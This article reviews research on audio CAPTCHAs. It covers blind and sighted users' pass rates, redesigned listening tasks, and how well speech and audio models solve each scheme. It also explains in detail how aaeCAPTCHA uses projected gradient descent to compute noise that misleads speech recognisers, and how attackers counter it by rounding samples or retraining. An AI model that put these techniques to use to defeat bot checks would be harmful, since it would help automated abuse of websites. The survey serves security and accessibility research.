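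The solvers that transcribe the audio passed Character 93% to 97% of the time, as expected for a task that only requires counting spoken digits. The lowest score, 17% (five of 30 clips), may be due to guessing, since random guesses would score about the same if six counts were equally likely.

The same transcribing solvers passed Math only 13% to 23% of the time. GPT-4o can add small numbers, so the errors probably came from the transcripts. Qwen-Audio-Chat's pass rate rose from 23% to 63% when it was told to reason step by step. Its successor passed only 3% of the time with the same instruction, so testing only the newer model would have made the scheme look fairly secure.

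Wording also mattered on Telephone, where GPT-4o-Transcript's success rate rose from 10% to 30% when the researchers added hints about the task. Even this scheme, which resisted the solvers best, would therefore need strict limits on retries.

MTCaptcha's results partly support the Decaptcha team's untested belief that people can follow a voice over music better than software can. The transcribing solvers passed MTCaptcha 10% to 17% of the time, while people passed an estimated 93% of the time. But Qwen-Audio-Chat, a model that can handle sounds other than speech, reached 47%, so people's advantage over it was much smaller.

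None of these solvers was among the strongest available in 2026, since Qwen-Audio-Chat dates from 2023 and Qwen2-Audio from 2024. Their high solve rates are therefore solid evidence that a scheme is weak, but newer solvers may break the schemes on which these models scored low.

### The worst of three listeners

The scoring makes the human results look worse than they are. Three people heard each clip, and Ding and colleagues recorded the highest number of attempts any of them needed. Google's first-attempt success rate of 23.33% therefore means that all three listeners passed on the first try for seven of its 30 clips, not that 23.33% of individual attempts succeeded.

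The clip rate gives an estimate of the individual rate. If each listener passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, all three pass with probability *p*³. Setting *p*³ = 0.2333 gives *p* ≈ 0.62, so a typical listener would pass a Google clip on the first try about 62% of the time. But a clip that is hard for one person is usually hard for others too, which would make the true average lower than 62%.

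Even without the assumption of independence, the individual success rate in this sample must lie between 23% and 74%. Google's 30 clips produced 90 first attempts, three per clip. Everyone passed seven of the clips, which gives 21 successes. At least one person failed each of the other 23 clips, so at most two people passed each one, adding between 0 and 46 successes. The total is therefore between 21 and 67 out of 90.

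Even the top of that range is below nine of the ten machine results for Google, so on these clips software passed the test more often than people did, however the listeners' failures were distributed. The best solver also beat the estimated human rate on Character and matched it on Geetest. On the other four schemes, people outscored the best solver by roughly 30 to 46 points.

The average human rate of 61.90% across the seven schemes is also a rate for three people in a row. With the same correction, the individual estimates average about 83%. That is about 33 points above the transcribing solvers' 49.99%, rather than the 12 points suggested by the uncorrected rate. Against the best solver for each scheme, the gap is about 14 points.

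On five of the 30 Google clips, at least one of the three listeners needed more than three tries.

Of the study's 63 participants, 36 were visually impaired, a much larger share than in most earlier work. The published design, 20 batches of clips with three listeners each, accounts for only 60 participants. The participants were unpaid volunteers, mostly between 40 and 60 years old. The researchers explained the task and watched them over video calls, help that people don't get when they meet a CAPTCHA on a website.

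Ding and colleagues conclude that many audio CAPTCHAs are difficult for people, "especially those with disabilities". The success rates they report combine visually impaired and sighted participants, so they cannot support the claim about disabilities. Blind participants may have done worse because of the interface, or better because many listen to fast synthetic speech every day.

### Replacing speech with other sounds

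Arkose Labs, the company behind one of the seven schemes, argues that audio CAPTCHAs should not use speech. Some people with impaired vision now use AI agents to browse for them, and the agents' traffic looks the same to a website as an attacker's. Arkose Labs points out that if an agent can understand a spoken challenge, so can any comparable speech recogniser, and that making the speech harder for machines makes it less accessible. The company recommends non-speech sounds and sells a product that uses them.

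The argument against using speech in audio CAPTCHAs fits the record of reCAPTCHA, but it also applies to other sounds once a model can recognise them. The solvers that transcribe audio passed Arkose's challenge 23% to 30% of the time. Qwen-Audio-Chat, which processes the sounds directly, solved 13% of the clips with a plain request and 47% when told to reason step by step.

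## Redesigned listening tasks tested with blind users

Besides changing the noise, a designer can make an audio CAPTCHA easier by changing what listeners have to do with the sound or how they enter the answer. Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, report that none of fifteen blind high-school students in a programming class could solve the audio CAPTCHA that the course required. Bigham and Cavender collected ten types of audio CAPTCHA from sites including AOL, Facebook, Google and PayPal, and tested them remotely on 89 blind and 73 sighted people.

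Blind participants passed 43% of the clips on the first try and took 50.9 seconds per clip on average. Sighted participants passed 39% of the audio clips but took only 22.8 seconds. The sighted group passed nearly 80% of visual CAPTCHAs, in 9.9 seconds. Second and third tries rarely helped either group.

Sighted people could reach the answer box with a mouse and still failed most of the clips, so the recordings must have caused many of the errors. The extra 28 seconds that blind participants spent on each clip more likely came from using a screen reader.

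### Playback controls in the answer box

Bigham and Cavender then redesigned the answer box so that it also controlled playback, without changing the clips. The full stop plays or pauses the clip, the comma goes back one second, and the slash skips forward. A listener can type a character, pause, replay an unclear one and continue without leaving the box.

In a follow-up study, the new controls raised blind participants' first-try success rate from 42.9% to 68.5% and cut the average number of attempts from 2.21 to 1.56. The gain is 26 percentage points, which Bigham and Cavender report as a 59% improvement relative to the old rate. The new rate is also well above the 39% that sighted people achieved with ordinary controls, which suggests that going back one second helps people hear the characters as well as find the answer box.

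The improved answer box does not help attackers, because a bot works on the sound file and never needs the box. Easier recordings, however, may help them. Bigham told Marketplace in *Why blind internet users are angry with Google, CAPTCHA* (2013) that the schemes people found easier were "probably the ones that were most easy for computer programs to solve".

### Pressing a key when the bell rings

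*The SoundsRight CAPTCHA* (Lazar, Feng and colleagues, 2012) presents a task that requires no typing. SoundsRight plays ten everyday sounds in a row, and the listener presses the space bar each time a named sound, such as a bell or a piano, occurs. The listener has to remember only the name of that sound. In three rounds of testing with 20 blind users, more than 90% of attempts succeeded.

The library held only 20 sounds, with no noise over them, so an attacker could have labelled them all in minutes. In *Investigating the effects of sound masking on the use of audio CAPTCHAs*, Olalere, Feng and colleagues (2014) measured how adding noise would affect listeners. They played conversation, laughter or an orchestra warming up behind the sounds, which were 0, 2 or 4 dB louder than the background. Twenty blind and 20 sighted people each did ten challenges at each level and ten with no background.

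Blind participants failed 8.5% of the challenges without noise and 16.25% across all four conditions, which implies about 19% with noise. The type of background made no significant difference. Sighted participants failed almost twice as often, 30.75% overall. Some said that their minds wandered or that they pressed the key by reflex. Olalere and colleagues expected the noise to hinder bots but did not test this with a solver.

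SoundsRight also gives up convenience for security. The 2014 version took 36 seconds, allowed no replay, and failed anyone who missed a single target. The fixed length stops a bot from finishing faster than a person, but a bot can run many sessions at once.

### Speech that recognisers get wrong

*Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Usable and Secure Audio reCAPTCHA* (2019), by Jain, Tripathi and colleagues, presents reCAPGen, a system that uses speech, which SoundsRight avoided. It replaces random digits with words from old radio programmes, podcasts and YouTube lectures, and picks the clips automatically.

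The system first runs each recording through IBM's speech recogniser, which gives every word a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then looks for two neighbouring words, one scoring above 0.85 and the other below 0.5. In a check against manual transcripts, the recogniser had got 97.5% of the high-scoring words right and 89% of the low-scoring ones wrong. The system uses the high-scoring word, called the "control word", to grade the answer. It collects people's answers to the other word, which the recogniser probably got wrong, as a transcription.

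Filters then remove any clip that has more than one speaker, an offensive control word, or a control word of three letters or fewer. People in a pilot test identified these short words only 18% of the time. A second recogniser must also identify the same control word. About 78% of candidate clips fail, so ten minutes of recording yields two or three usable clips.

Software can still recognise the control word at this stage, so the system adds noise. It searches for the lowest noise level at which both IBM's and Google's recognisers get the word wrong, and discards the clip if they still get it right at a preset maximum. The noise covers the whole clip because sudden changes distracted people in the pilot. The recogniser's original failure helps to choose the clip, but a bot can pass without knowing the difficult word, so the protection comes from the noise.

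Jain and colleagues made three tasks from these recordings and compared them with Google's ten-digit clips. In the Last Two Words task, participants heard a phrase of five to seven words and repeated only the last two. They answered all four types of CAPTCHA aloud, and Google's speech recogniser transcribed their replies. A word answer passed if the control word was off by at most one letter.

The participants were 60 sighted workers on Mechanical Turk and 19 visually impaired people at training centres in India, ten of them completely blind. Each person attempted fifteen clips per task. The table gives first-attempt success rates and average times.

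| Task | Example of what plays | What the listener says | Sighted | Visually impaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Digits | Ten digits | All ten digits | 89.0%, 33.3 s | 26.7%, 73.6 s |
| Two Words | "have taken" | "have taken" | 74.2%, 7.4 s | 75.1%, 12.6 s |
| Last Two Words | "and some biographers have taken" | "have taken" | 78.2%, 9.6 s | 81.3%, 14.5 s |
| Full Phrase | "some biographers have taken the position" | The whole phrase | 74.7%, 12.5 s | 75.3%, 19.4 s |

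Much of the difficulty in the digit task was memory. Sighted participants wrote the digits down as they heard them, while visually impaired participants tried to memorise all ten and played each clip 3.8 times on average. Nobody had to type, so typing cannot explain the 62-point gap. Language probably doesn't explain it either, because the two groups did about equally well on the word tasks, even though the visually impaired participants were all Indian and the sighted participants mostly American.

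Last Two Words puts the least strain on memory while still giving the listener some context. Seventeen of the 19 visually impaired participants named it among their two favourites. But its lead over Two Words is only four to six points, and the study reports no significant difference in success between the word tasks. The extra words also help recognisers, so reCAPGen had to add more noise to these clips, about 1.8 dB on average. Some sighted people complained that they could not tell which two words were the last until the clip ended.

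The success rates exclude skipped clips. Sighted participants skipped the word tasks more often than the digit tasks, usually because a clip cut a word in half, so the rates slightly overstate how well the word tasks worked.

Jain and colleagues attacked their clips with speech recognisers from Microsoft and Amazon, which reCAPGen had not used to set the noise. The recognisers transcribed none of the clips correctly, and only 0.7% after a program had removed some of the noise. A classifier of the kind that broke the early digit CAPTCHAs solved fewer than 0.1% of the Two Words clips, because the answer could be almost any English word.

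On those figures, the gap between people and software on Last Two Words would be close to 80 points, but the two may have been scored differently. People needed only the control word to pass. If a clip counted as "correctly transcribed" only when the software got every word, the software also had to identify a word chosen because a recogniser had failed on it.

The recordings are also a weakness. Jain and colleagues avoided songs and films because the words are easy to find online, but an attacker might still match a noisy clip to the original podcast or lecture and run a recogniser on the clean version.

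The design can keep up with better recognisers by including them in the noise check. But if a new recogniser works in heavier noise, the system has to either add more noise, which makes the clips harder for listeners, or discard more clips. Once a recogniser is as accurate as people are in noise, any noise that defeats it will also prevent people from understanding the clip.

### Four new tasks against a standard clip

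Fanelle and colleagues, one of whom is blind, tested the widest range of tasks. They recruited 67 visually impaired people, 38 in the United States, 22 in India and the rest elsewhere. All but one used a screen reader, and the other used a magnifier. The study ran over three sessions at least a week apart, and about half of the participants completed all three.

The baseline, or control, imitated the standard clip of random letters and digits. The researchers compared it with four prototypes:

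| Task | What the listener does | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Types every character | 8G6JVF | 8G6JVF |
| Pauses | Types every character, with two seconds between them | 010J14 | 010J14 |
| Math | Adds and subtracts single digits | 8 + 4 − 2 − 1 + 9 | 18 |
| Character | Counts how often one character occurs | The letter "s" in 3sjkS49sxo | 3 |
| Categories | Counts the sounds of one kind | Birds among robin, train, motor, owl, rooster | 3 |

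Synthetic voices read the characters and numbers at varying speeds and pitches. All five tasks had background noise at the same level, and the clips lasted 16 to 18 seconds. The prototypes began with a second of silence so people could move to the answer box before the first sound. The control had no silence at the start because existing CAPTCHAs had none.

In each session, participants solved one control clip and three clips of every prototype. The next table gives the results, including the share of responses in which participants preferred each prototype to the control.

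| Task | Success rate, first session | Success rate, all sessions | Average time | Preferred to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 32% | 42.9% | 53.6 s | – |
| Pauses | 72% | 76.2% | 35.4 s | 73% |
| Math | 83% | 89.2% | 31.7 s | 52% |
| Character | 89% | 86.9% | 32.7 s | 67% |
| Categories | 56% | 70.3% | 31.1 s | 61% |

Participants were significantly faster and more accurate with all four prototypes than with the control. Because the noise level was the same throughout, the gains came from the task and its timing. The Pauses prototype shows this most clearly because people still had to type a string of random characters. The longer gaps gave them time to type each character and hear the screen reader speak it before the next one arrived. One participant was interrupted halfway through, wrote down the last few characters, and replayed the clip for the rest.

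The comparison with the control still somewhat favors the prototypes. The control clips lacked the opening second of silence, so people may have missed the first character while moving to the box. The control also came first in each session, before participants had warmed up.

The study used only three control clips, and their pass rates varied widely. Participants passed the clip in the first session 32% of the time and the clip in the second 17%, the lowest rate of all 39 clips in the study. For the average to reach 42.9%, they must have passed the third clip roughly 80% to 90% of the time. Fanelle and colleagues accounted for differences between clips in their statistical analysis and still found an advantage for every prototype, but three control clips are too few to establish the size of that advantage.

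For a website, the first session matters more than the average, because many visitors will never have seen the task before. Categories looks much weaker in the first session, at 56%. Some of its errors came from disagreement about what belonged in a category. A few people questioned whether a rooster counts as a bird, and two associated its crow with their alarm clocks. The advantage of Categories is that it needs no English beyond the instructions, which a site can translate.

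Character's instructions told people to type "the sum" of the times they heard 6, which left one participant unsure whether three sixes should give 3 or 18. Rhyming letters, such as "b", "d" and "p", were also hard to tell apart.

The math task had the highest success rate overall, but the fewest people liked it. One American participant found it easy but objected that sighted visitors don't have to do arithmetic to get into a website. The same participant worried about children and people with cognitive disabilities. The task spares users from remembering a string but requires arithmetic, which some people cannot manage.

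The other ratings reveal little about which task people liked. Participants gave the top score for usability to 1,916 of the 2,247 challenges, and for satisfaction to 1,865. In the statistical model, Character and Categories are more usable than Math and Pauses, and Pauses ranks last, while the paper's summary of the ratings puts Math last.

### Short answers are easy to guess

When listeners only have to remember one small number, a bot can guess the answer more easily. For Character and Categories, Fanelle and colleagues put the chance of a correct random guess at 9%, assuming ten items per clip. Pauses has far more possible answers because it still uses a random string.

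The real success rate for random guessing was probably higher. The nine Categories clips contained 48 sounds, about five each. With five sounds there are six possible counts, from zero to five, so a random guess passes 17% of the time.

Counts also cluster, as the totals in Math do. If a clip has ten sounds and each has a 30% chance of being a bird, the probability of exactly three birds is 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 27%. A bot that always answers "3" would pass more than a quarter of these challenges without processing any sound. Making every count equally likely would only bring the rate back to 9%. Longer clips would lower it further, but they would take more time and give people more chances to lose count.

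Fanelle and colleagues also ran the spoken clips through Google's speech recogniser. They counted a clip as broken if the software transcribed all of it. It fully transcribed six of the nine Pauses clips, two of the nine Math clips, one of the nine Character clips and none of the three control clips.

The Pauses result fits the history of digit CAPTCHAs, in which silence between characters helped solvers separate them. But three control clips are too few to show that the standard design was safer, because a recogniser that could transcribe half of such clips would still fail on all three one time in eight.

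Requiring a complete transcription suits Pauses and Math, where a single wrong item usually makes the answer wrong, but it makes Character look safer than it is. A program counting the letter "s" in 3sjkS49sxo can mistake "j" for "k" and still answer 3. In January 2026, Ding and colleagues scored final answers instead, and their best solvers passed Character 97% of the time and Math 63%.

Categories had the same problem. No ready-made service could classify everyday sounds at the time, so Fanelle and colleagues trained their own classifier on AudioSet, Google's collection of more than two million labelled sound clips. It classified 29 of the 48 sounds correctly (60%) but got no clip entirely right. However, errors in a count can cancel out, so a program that misses an owl and mistakes a motor for a bird still gets the right total. The classifier may therefore have passed some clips that the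 researchers recorded as unbroken.

Fanelle and colleagues concluded that motivated attackers could break all five tasks, and recommended their designs only for low-risk uses such as comment forms.

A contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for the software behind Wikipedia, suggested a way to make Categories harder to guess. Listeners would press a button at each target sound instead of counting, much as they do in SoundsRight. If three of ten sounds are targets, there are 120 ways to place them, so a bot that knows the number and presses at random passes 0.8% of the time. If any number of the ten can be targets, there are 1,024 possible patterns. Listeners would not have to keep count, but they would have to react on time and may fail because of one mistake. The change would not stop a program that can recognise the sounds, since it can press the button too.

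## aaeCAPTCHA: noise computed to mislead a speech recogniser

Redesigned tasks helped listeners, but a program could still answer once it recognised the sounds. *aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022) kept the ordinary transcription task and changed the noise. Listeners hear 6 to 12 words from an audiobook and type them. An algorithm searches for the noise most likely to disrupt one particular speech recogniser and adds it to the voice.

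Researchers had mostly computed such noise to attack voice assistants, where it has to be too faint for bystanders to notice. A CAPTCHA can use louder noise because listeners only need to understand the words.

### A small change that alters the transcript

A digital recording is a list of numbers, or samples, that trace the sound wave. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz there are 16,000 samples per second, and in the usual 16-bit format each lies between −32,768 and 32,767. Write x for the recording and f for the recogniser, so that f(x) is the transcript. An adversarial perturbation is a second list of numbers, δ, that meets two conditions:

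f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first condition is that adding δ to the recording changes the transcript. The second limits ‖δ‖∞, the largest value in δ ignoring sign, to ε. Hossen and Hei settled on ε = 350, about 1% of the largest value a sample can take. Speech rarely comes near that maximum, so the noise is more noticeable than one might expect from the 1% figure. On average, the noise had about one thirty-ninth of the speech's energy, or 16 dB less.

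Any wrong transcript satisfies this definition, so the perturbation is called "untargeted". Someone attacking a voice assistant usually wants it to hear a particular false command, which takes far more computation to produce. Hossen and Hei cite a targeted method that needs about an hour per clip on one graphics card. Their own untargeted method made 500 clips in under four minutes on a server with four graphics cards.

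The definition uses the ceiling ε as a proxy for intelligibility instead of referring to listeners directly. Hossen and Hei chose the range of ε from experience and early trials because they had no standard way to measure how much noise listeners can tolerate.

### Raising the recogniser's loss

To improve δ gradually, the designer needs a measure of how close the recogniser is to making a mistake. Hossen and Hei used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, the loss function of Mozilla's open-source recogniser DeepSpeech.

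For each short frame of sound, DeepSpeech gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank". Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks turns a sequence of these symbols, one per frame, into text. Over three frames, for example, five sequences produce the word "no": n-n-o, n-o-o, n-o-blank, n-blank-o and blank-n-o. The probability of "no" is the sum of their probabilities. The CTC loss is the negative natural logarithm of that sum, so it is 0.1 when the correct text has a probability of 0.9, and 6.9 when the probability is 0.001. Engineers train a recogniser by adjusting it to lower this loss, and the CAPTCHA designer raises the loss by changing the sound, without altering the recogniser.

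Hossen and Hei wrote the problem as minimising

ℓ = −c₁ · CTC(f(x + δ), y) + c₂ · ‖δ‖₂

Here y is the correct transcript, and ‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the noise (the square root of the sum of its squared samples). The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the terms. Because of the minus sign, a lower ℓ means a higher CTC loss. In practice, aaeCAPTCHA set c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0, so the second term vanished and only the ceiling ε limited the noise.

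They solved this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from δ = 0 and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇ℓ))

For each sample, the gradient ∇ℓ gives the rate at which ℓ would change if that sample rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so each update moves every sample by the step size α in the direction that lowers ℓ. The clip function then sets any value beyond ±ε to the nearer limit.

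Hossen and Hei used 50 updates with α = 40. If the gradient at a sample never changes sign, the noise there reaches the limit of 350 on the ninth update. The later updates matter because the gradient changes as the noise grows, so the noise at some samples has to move back in the opposite direction.

A method that needs less computation takes a single step of size ε. With ε = 350, it caused at least one error in 97% of clips and a word error rate of 63%. (The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so extra words can push it above 100%.) PGD caused errors in every clip and a word error rate of about 112%, with slightly less noise.

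### Why the direction of the noise matters

Computed noise can disrupt a speech recogniser more than random noise of the same energy because all its samples change the loss in the same direction. If g is the gradient of the CTC loss with respect to the audio, adding a small noise δ changes the loss by approximately g · δ, the sum of the products of each noise sample and the matching entry of g.

If the overall size of the noise is fixed at r, the sum is largest when δ is proportional to g, and equals r‖g‖₂. If δ points in a random direction, the products are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. On average only 1/n of the noise's energy lies along g, where n is the number of samples, so the typical change is r‖g‖₂/√n.

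A ten-second clip at 16 kHz has 160,000 samples, the square root of which is 400. In this approximation, random noise needs 400 times the amplitude of computed noise, or 160,000 times the energy (52 dB more), to change the loss by the same amount.

PGD limits the change to each sample instead of the total energy of the noise, which changes the ratio a little. Under that limit, the best small perturbation changes every sample by +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the gradient g at that sample. If the entries of g follow a bell curve, this perturbation moves the loss about 320 times as far as changing each sample by ε with a random sign.

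Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √n rule also holds, up to constant factors, for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between labels is nearly flat. With 160,000 dimensions, their proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 800,000 times the clip's distance from the boundary. The rule gives only the scale of the ratio. In a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, where √n is 50, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts the ratio at 15 or more.

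The 52 dB figure is far too high for a real CAPTCHA. Noise 52 dB louder than aaeCAPTCHA's would be 36 dB louder than the speech, and random noise defeats a recogniser at much lower levels by drowning out the words. The linear approximation covers only small changes, so it doesn't apply to noise that loud. It is also imperfect for the computed noise, so PGD has to recalculate the gradient at every step.

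In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) compared white noise with noise of equal energy computed by projected gradient descent (PGD). They added the noise, 20 dB below the speech, to a three-second stretch of each recording and transcribed the result with wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model. White noise left the word error rate within 0.2 percentage points of its normal 2%, while PGD noise raised it to between 12% and 17%.

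Hossen and Hei did not test equally loud random noise as a control. Some of the errors in their tests may therefore come from the loudness of the noise rather than the way it was computed, especially on recognisers other than DeepSpeech.

### Recognisers other than DeepSpeech

An attacker can use a different recogniser, so the CAPTCHA depends on transfer, the extent to which a perturbation computed against one model also misleads another. The linear approximation suggests why transfer happens. If the gradients of two recognisers meet at an angle θ, noise computed against the first changes the second's loss cos θ times as much as noise computed against the second directly. With a cosine of 0.1, the noise loses nine-tenths of its effect, but in a ten-second clip it would still be 40 times as effective as noise in a random direction.

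Hossen and Hei tested DeepSpeech, five other open recognisers and three commercial services on 500 perturbed clips. The commercial results date from January 2022. An attempt counted as a pass only if the recogniser got every word right. The table also shows the pass rates after the two countermeasures that helped attackers most.

| Recogniser | Clean speech | Perturbed speech | Perturbed, then rounded | After retraining on perturbed speech |
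|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech (the target) | 66.0% | 0% | 0% | 13.2% |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 68.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Jasper | 84.4% | 4.4% | 16.4% | 34.8% |
| Wave2Letter+ | 71.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% | – |
| Lingvo | 82.2% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| Kaldi | 59.2% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| Google | 61.6% | 17.6% | 23.4% | – |
| IBM Watson | 63.8% | 5.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Wit.ai | 68.0% | 12.2% | 17.2% | – |

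The noise transferred well to the open recognisers and less well to the commercial ones. This may be partly because the open models were trained on the same audiobook collection as DeepSpeech, which would make their weaknesses more alike. An attacker's own model could be trained on different data. For one clip, "yes he's mercurial in all his movements", Google returned "she's not coming out and all his new friends" and IBM returned "yes i can only".

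Hossen and Hei argued that commercial services cost too much for large-scale abuse. *Aura-CAPTCHA* cites a price of under a cent per challenge, so at a 17.6% pass rate, each pass would cost less than six cents.

An attacker can also try to clean the clip first. Hossen and Hei tested five kinds of preprocessing:

- rounding each sample to a multiple of a fixed number
- smoothing, which replaces each sample with the average or median of its neighbours
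- lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it
- filtering out high or low frequencies
- lossy compression, such as MP3

WaveGuard, a tool for detecting perturbed audio, relies on similar transformations. None of the transformations tested enabled DeepSpeech to pass more than 0.2% of the clips. On the other recognisers, rounding to multiples of 1,024 helped most, nearly quadrupling Jasper's pass rate. Clean-up can also damage the speech. MP3 compression, for example, cut Google's pass rate from 17.6% to 4.0%.

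### What the noise cost listeners

One hundred Mechanical Turk workers in the United States each transcribed twelve clips: two clean ones, two at each of four noise levels, and two from a variant designed to survive rounding. Hossen and Hei collected no personal details and report nothing about the workers' sight or use of screen readers, so the results can't show how well blind listeners would transcribe the clips.

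The next table compares the workers' results with those of three recognisers. Both the workers and the recognisers had to get every word right to pass, so their pass rates are comparable.

| Ceiling ε | Speech above noise | People passed | Average time | Google's word error rate | Google passed | Wit.ai passed | Jasper passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 85.1% | 41.8 s | 8.4% | 61.6% | 68.0% | 84.4% |
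| 250 | 17.7 dB | 76.7% | 43.8 s | 28.6% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 8.6% |
| 300 | 16.5 dB | 72.7% | 44.8 s | 32.3% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 5.6% |
| 350 | 15.9 dB | 74.2% | 48.9 s | 34.8% | 17.6% | 12.2% | 4.4% |
| 400 | 14.9 dB | 70.4% | 59.7 s | 35.5% | 18.0% | 11.0% | 3.4% |

On clean speech, people and the best recogniser scored equally well. At ε = 350, the noise lowered people's scores by 11 points and the best recogniser's by 67, leaving a gap of about 57 points. This is a much better trade-off than with random noise in the digit CAPTCHAs, at least against recognisers that have not been exposed to this noise before.

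The study is too small to show which noise level is best. Each human success rate is based on about 200 answers and could be off by six points, so the difference between ε = 250 and ε = 400 may be due to chance. The 11-point drop from clean speech to ε = 350 is probably real. Completion times distinguish the settings a little better. The median stayed between 27.5 and 29 seconds up to ε = 350, then rose to 48 seconds at ε = 400.

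Longer phrases were harder. At ε = 350, people passed 78% of six-word clips and 58% of twelve-word clips, compared with 92% and 75% without noise, although each figure comes from fewer than 40 answers.

The 74% may also be too optimistic, since Bao and colleagues rebuilt aaeCAPTCHA in 2026 and found that only 12% of 50 listeners passed.

### The attacker moves second

A website has to finalise the audio before anyone downloads it. An attacker can then save some clips, try every available recogniser and clean-up method on them, and use the best combination from then on. New recognisers can therefore only raise the highest machine success rate or leave it unchanged.

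At ε = 350, the attacker's success rate depended on the recogniser. DeepSpeech passed none of the clips, Jasper, the best open recogniser, passed 4.4%, and Google passed 17.6%. Rounding the samples first raised Google's rate to 23.4%.

Retraining the recognisers weakened aaeCAPTCHA the most. Hossen and Hei perturbed a separate set of recordings with the same algorithm and settings, then trained five recognisers on them. Jasper's pass rate rose to 34.8%, so a bot using it would pass about one in three attempts. The gap between Jasper and people narrowed from 57 percentage points to 39.

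The aaeCAPTCHA paper calls this a theoretical bound because the simulated attacker knew the algorithm and its exact settings. Real attackers would know less, but they have other ways to get training data. In the attacks on digit CAPTCHAs, a few hundred hand-labelled clips were enough.

Shekhar, Moh and Moh (2019), in *Exploring Adversaries to Defend Audio CAPTCHA*, had already found the same pattern with spoken digits. Their solvers broke 99% to 100% of CAPTCHAs with no or medium background noise, and 85% of those with loud noise. They then perturbed the clips with the basic iterative method, which takes repeated small steps much like PGD, and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Shekhar (2019), in *Breaking Audio Captcha using Machine Learning/Deep Learning and Related Defense Mechanism*, reports that this stopped nearly all attacks by solvers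 that had not been trained on perturbed audio. After retraining, the solvers still broke 25% to 36% of the CAPTCHAs.

Shekhar and her co-authors concluded that the defence works as long as the attacker has less than 45% of the samples from each kind of perturbed data. But other studies consider a CAPTCHA broken at a success rate of 1% or 5%, and by those standards even the lower rate after retraining, 25%, would count as a break.

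A site can respond to each of these countermeasures by recalculating its noise. Hossen and Hei did this for rounding by including the rounding step in the PGD calculation, with an approximate gradient because rounding has no useful one. The new noise cut Jasper's pass rate on rounded clips from 16.4% to 6.0%. Google's rate fell less, from 23.4% to 18.4%, and Wit.ai's only from 17.2% to 16.4%, so the figures don't support their claim that the noise reduced the rate significantly for every recogniser.

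To counter retraining, Hossen and Hei computed new noise from the retrained DeepSpeech. Jasper, retrained on the old noise, passed about 14% of the new clips, and the other recognisers passed less than 7%. An attacker could retrain again on them. Hossen and Hei concede that a site is unlikely to keep retraining its target recogniser and regenerating its audio. The site also gets poor feedback, because it cannot easily tell whether a correct answer came from a person or a bot.

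The recordings are a weakness here, as they were in reCAPGen. The clips came from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, although Hossen and Hei assumed that the attacker has no access to the originals. With speech 16 dB above the noise, a perturbed clip would have a correlation of about 0.99 with its original if the two are aligned and the noise is unrelated to the speech. An attacker could find the original in the collection and copy its transcript. A real site would need private recordings or synthetic speech.

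### Newer speech models

The recognisers in these tests are now old, and research from 2026 gives mixed results on how well computed noise works against their successors. The noise transfers best between closely related models. Many organisations fine-tune a public model such as Whisper, meaning that they train it further on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed noise against four public models and tested it on fine-tuned copies in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The copies' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

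That noise was at least 27 dB below the speech, about 11 dB fainter than aaeCAPTCHA's. A site that knew which public model an attacker had started from could therefore mislead the attacker's private version with noise that people barely notice.

The attacker can again respond by retraining. Ordinary training on perturbed speech brought the average down to 42.8%, and Nafez and colleagues' method brought it down to 27.8%. Much of the improvement came from training on noise computed against the fixed public model, which the noise-maker would use. Retraining raised the error rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 18.9%, a minor drawback for a CAPTCHA solver. Preprocessing helped less, and Nafez and colleagues report that it often failed to remove the noise.

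A word error rate of 27.8% may not be high enough to protect a site. If errors were independent, a solver with that rate would get all nine words of a typical aaeCAPTCHA phrase right only 5% of the time. But errors cluster, as they did with spoken digits, so the true rate would probably be higher. The same calculation predicts a 2% pass rate for Google, which had a word error rate of 34.8% on aaeCAPTCHA, but its actual pass rate was 17.6%.

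A site can also respond to a retrained recogniser by building a substitute for it and computing new noise against that substitute. When Nafez and colleagues did this, error rates rose from 17–33% to 37–49%. However, the method required knowledge of the public model and the retraining procedure, which a website would have to guess.

Noise transfers less reliably between different families of models. Xie and colleagues trained a program to generate noise against wav2vec 2.0. At its strongest, the noise caused a word error rate of 36% on that model and 19% on HuBERT, which has a similar design. On Whisper-small, which processes sound differently and uses the surrounding words to settle unclear ones, the error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. This noise was 4 dB fainter than aaeCAPTCHA's and covered only three seconds, so louder noise over a whole clip might cause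 more errors.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found that attacks can transfer between model families in the other direction. Audio made to mislead Whisper-small also misled larger and smaller versions of Whisper, as well as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models. The attack altered a learned description of the speech and rebuilt the sound from it, instead of adding noise directly to the waveform.

A designer who cannot predict the attacker's model can compute noise against several models at once. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) explored this approach in *Improving the Security of Audio CAPTCHAs With Adversarial Examples*. They also replaced the step-by-step search with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network produces the noise, the other makes the result more like the target sound, and a threshold limits the size of the change. They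 report that the noise greatly reduced the accuracy of automatic solvers on several types of audio CAPTCHA.

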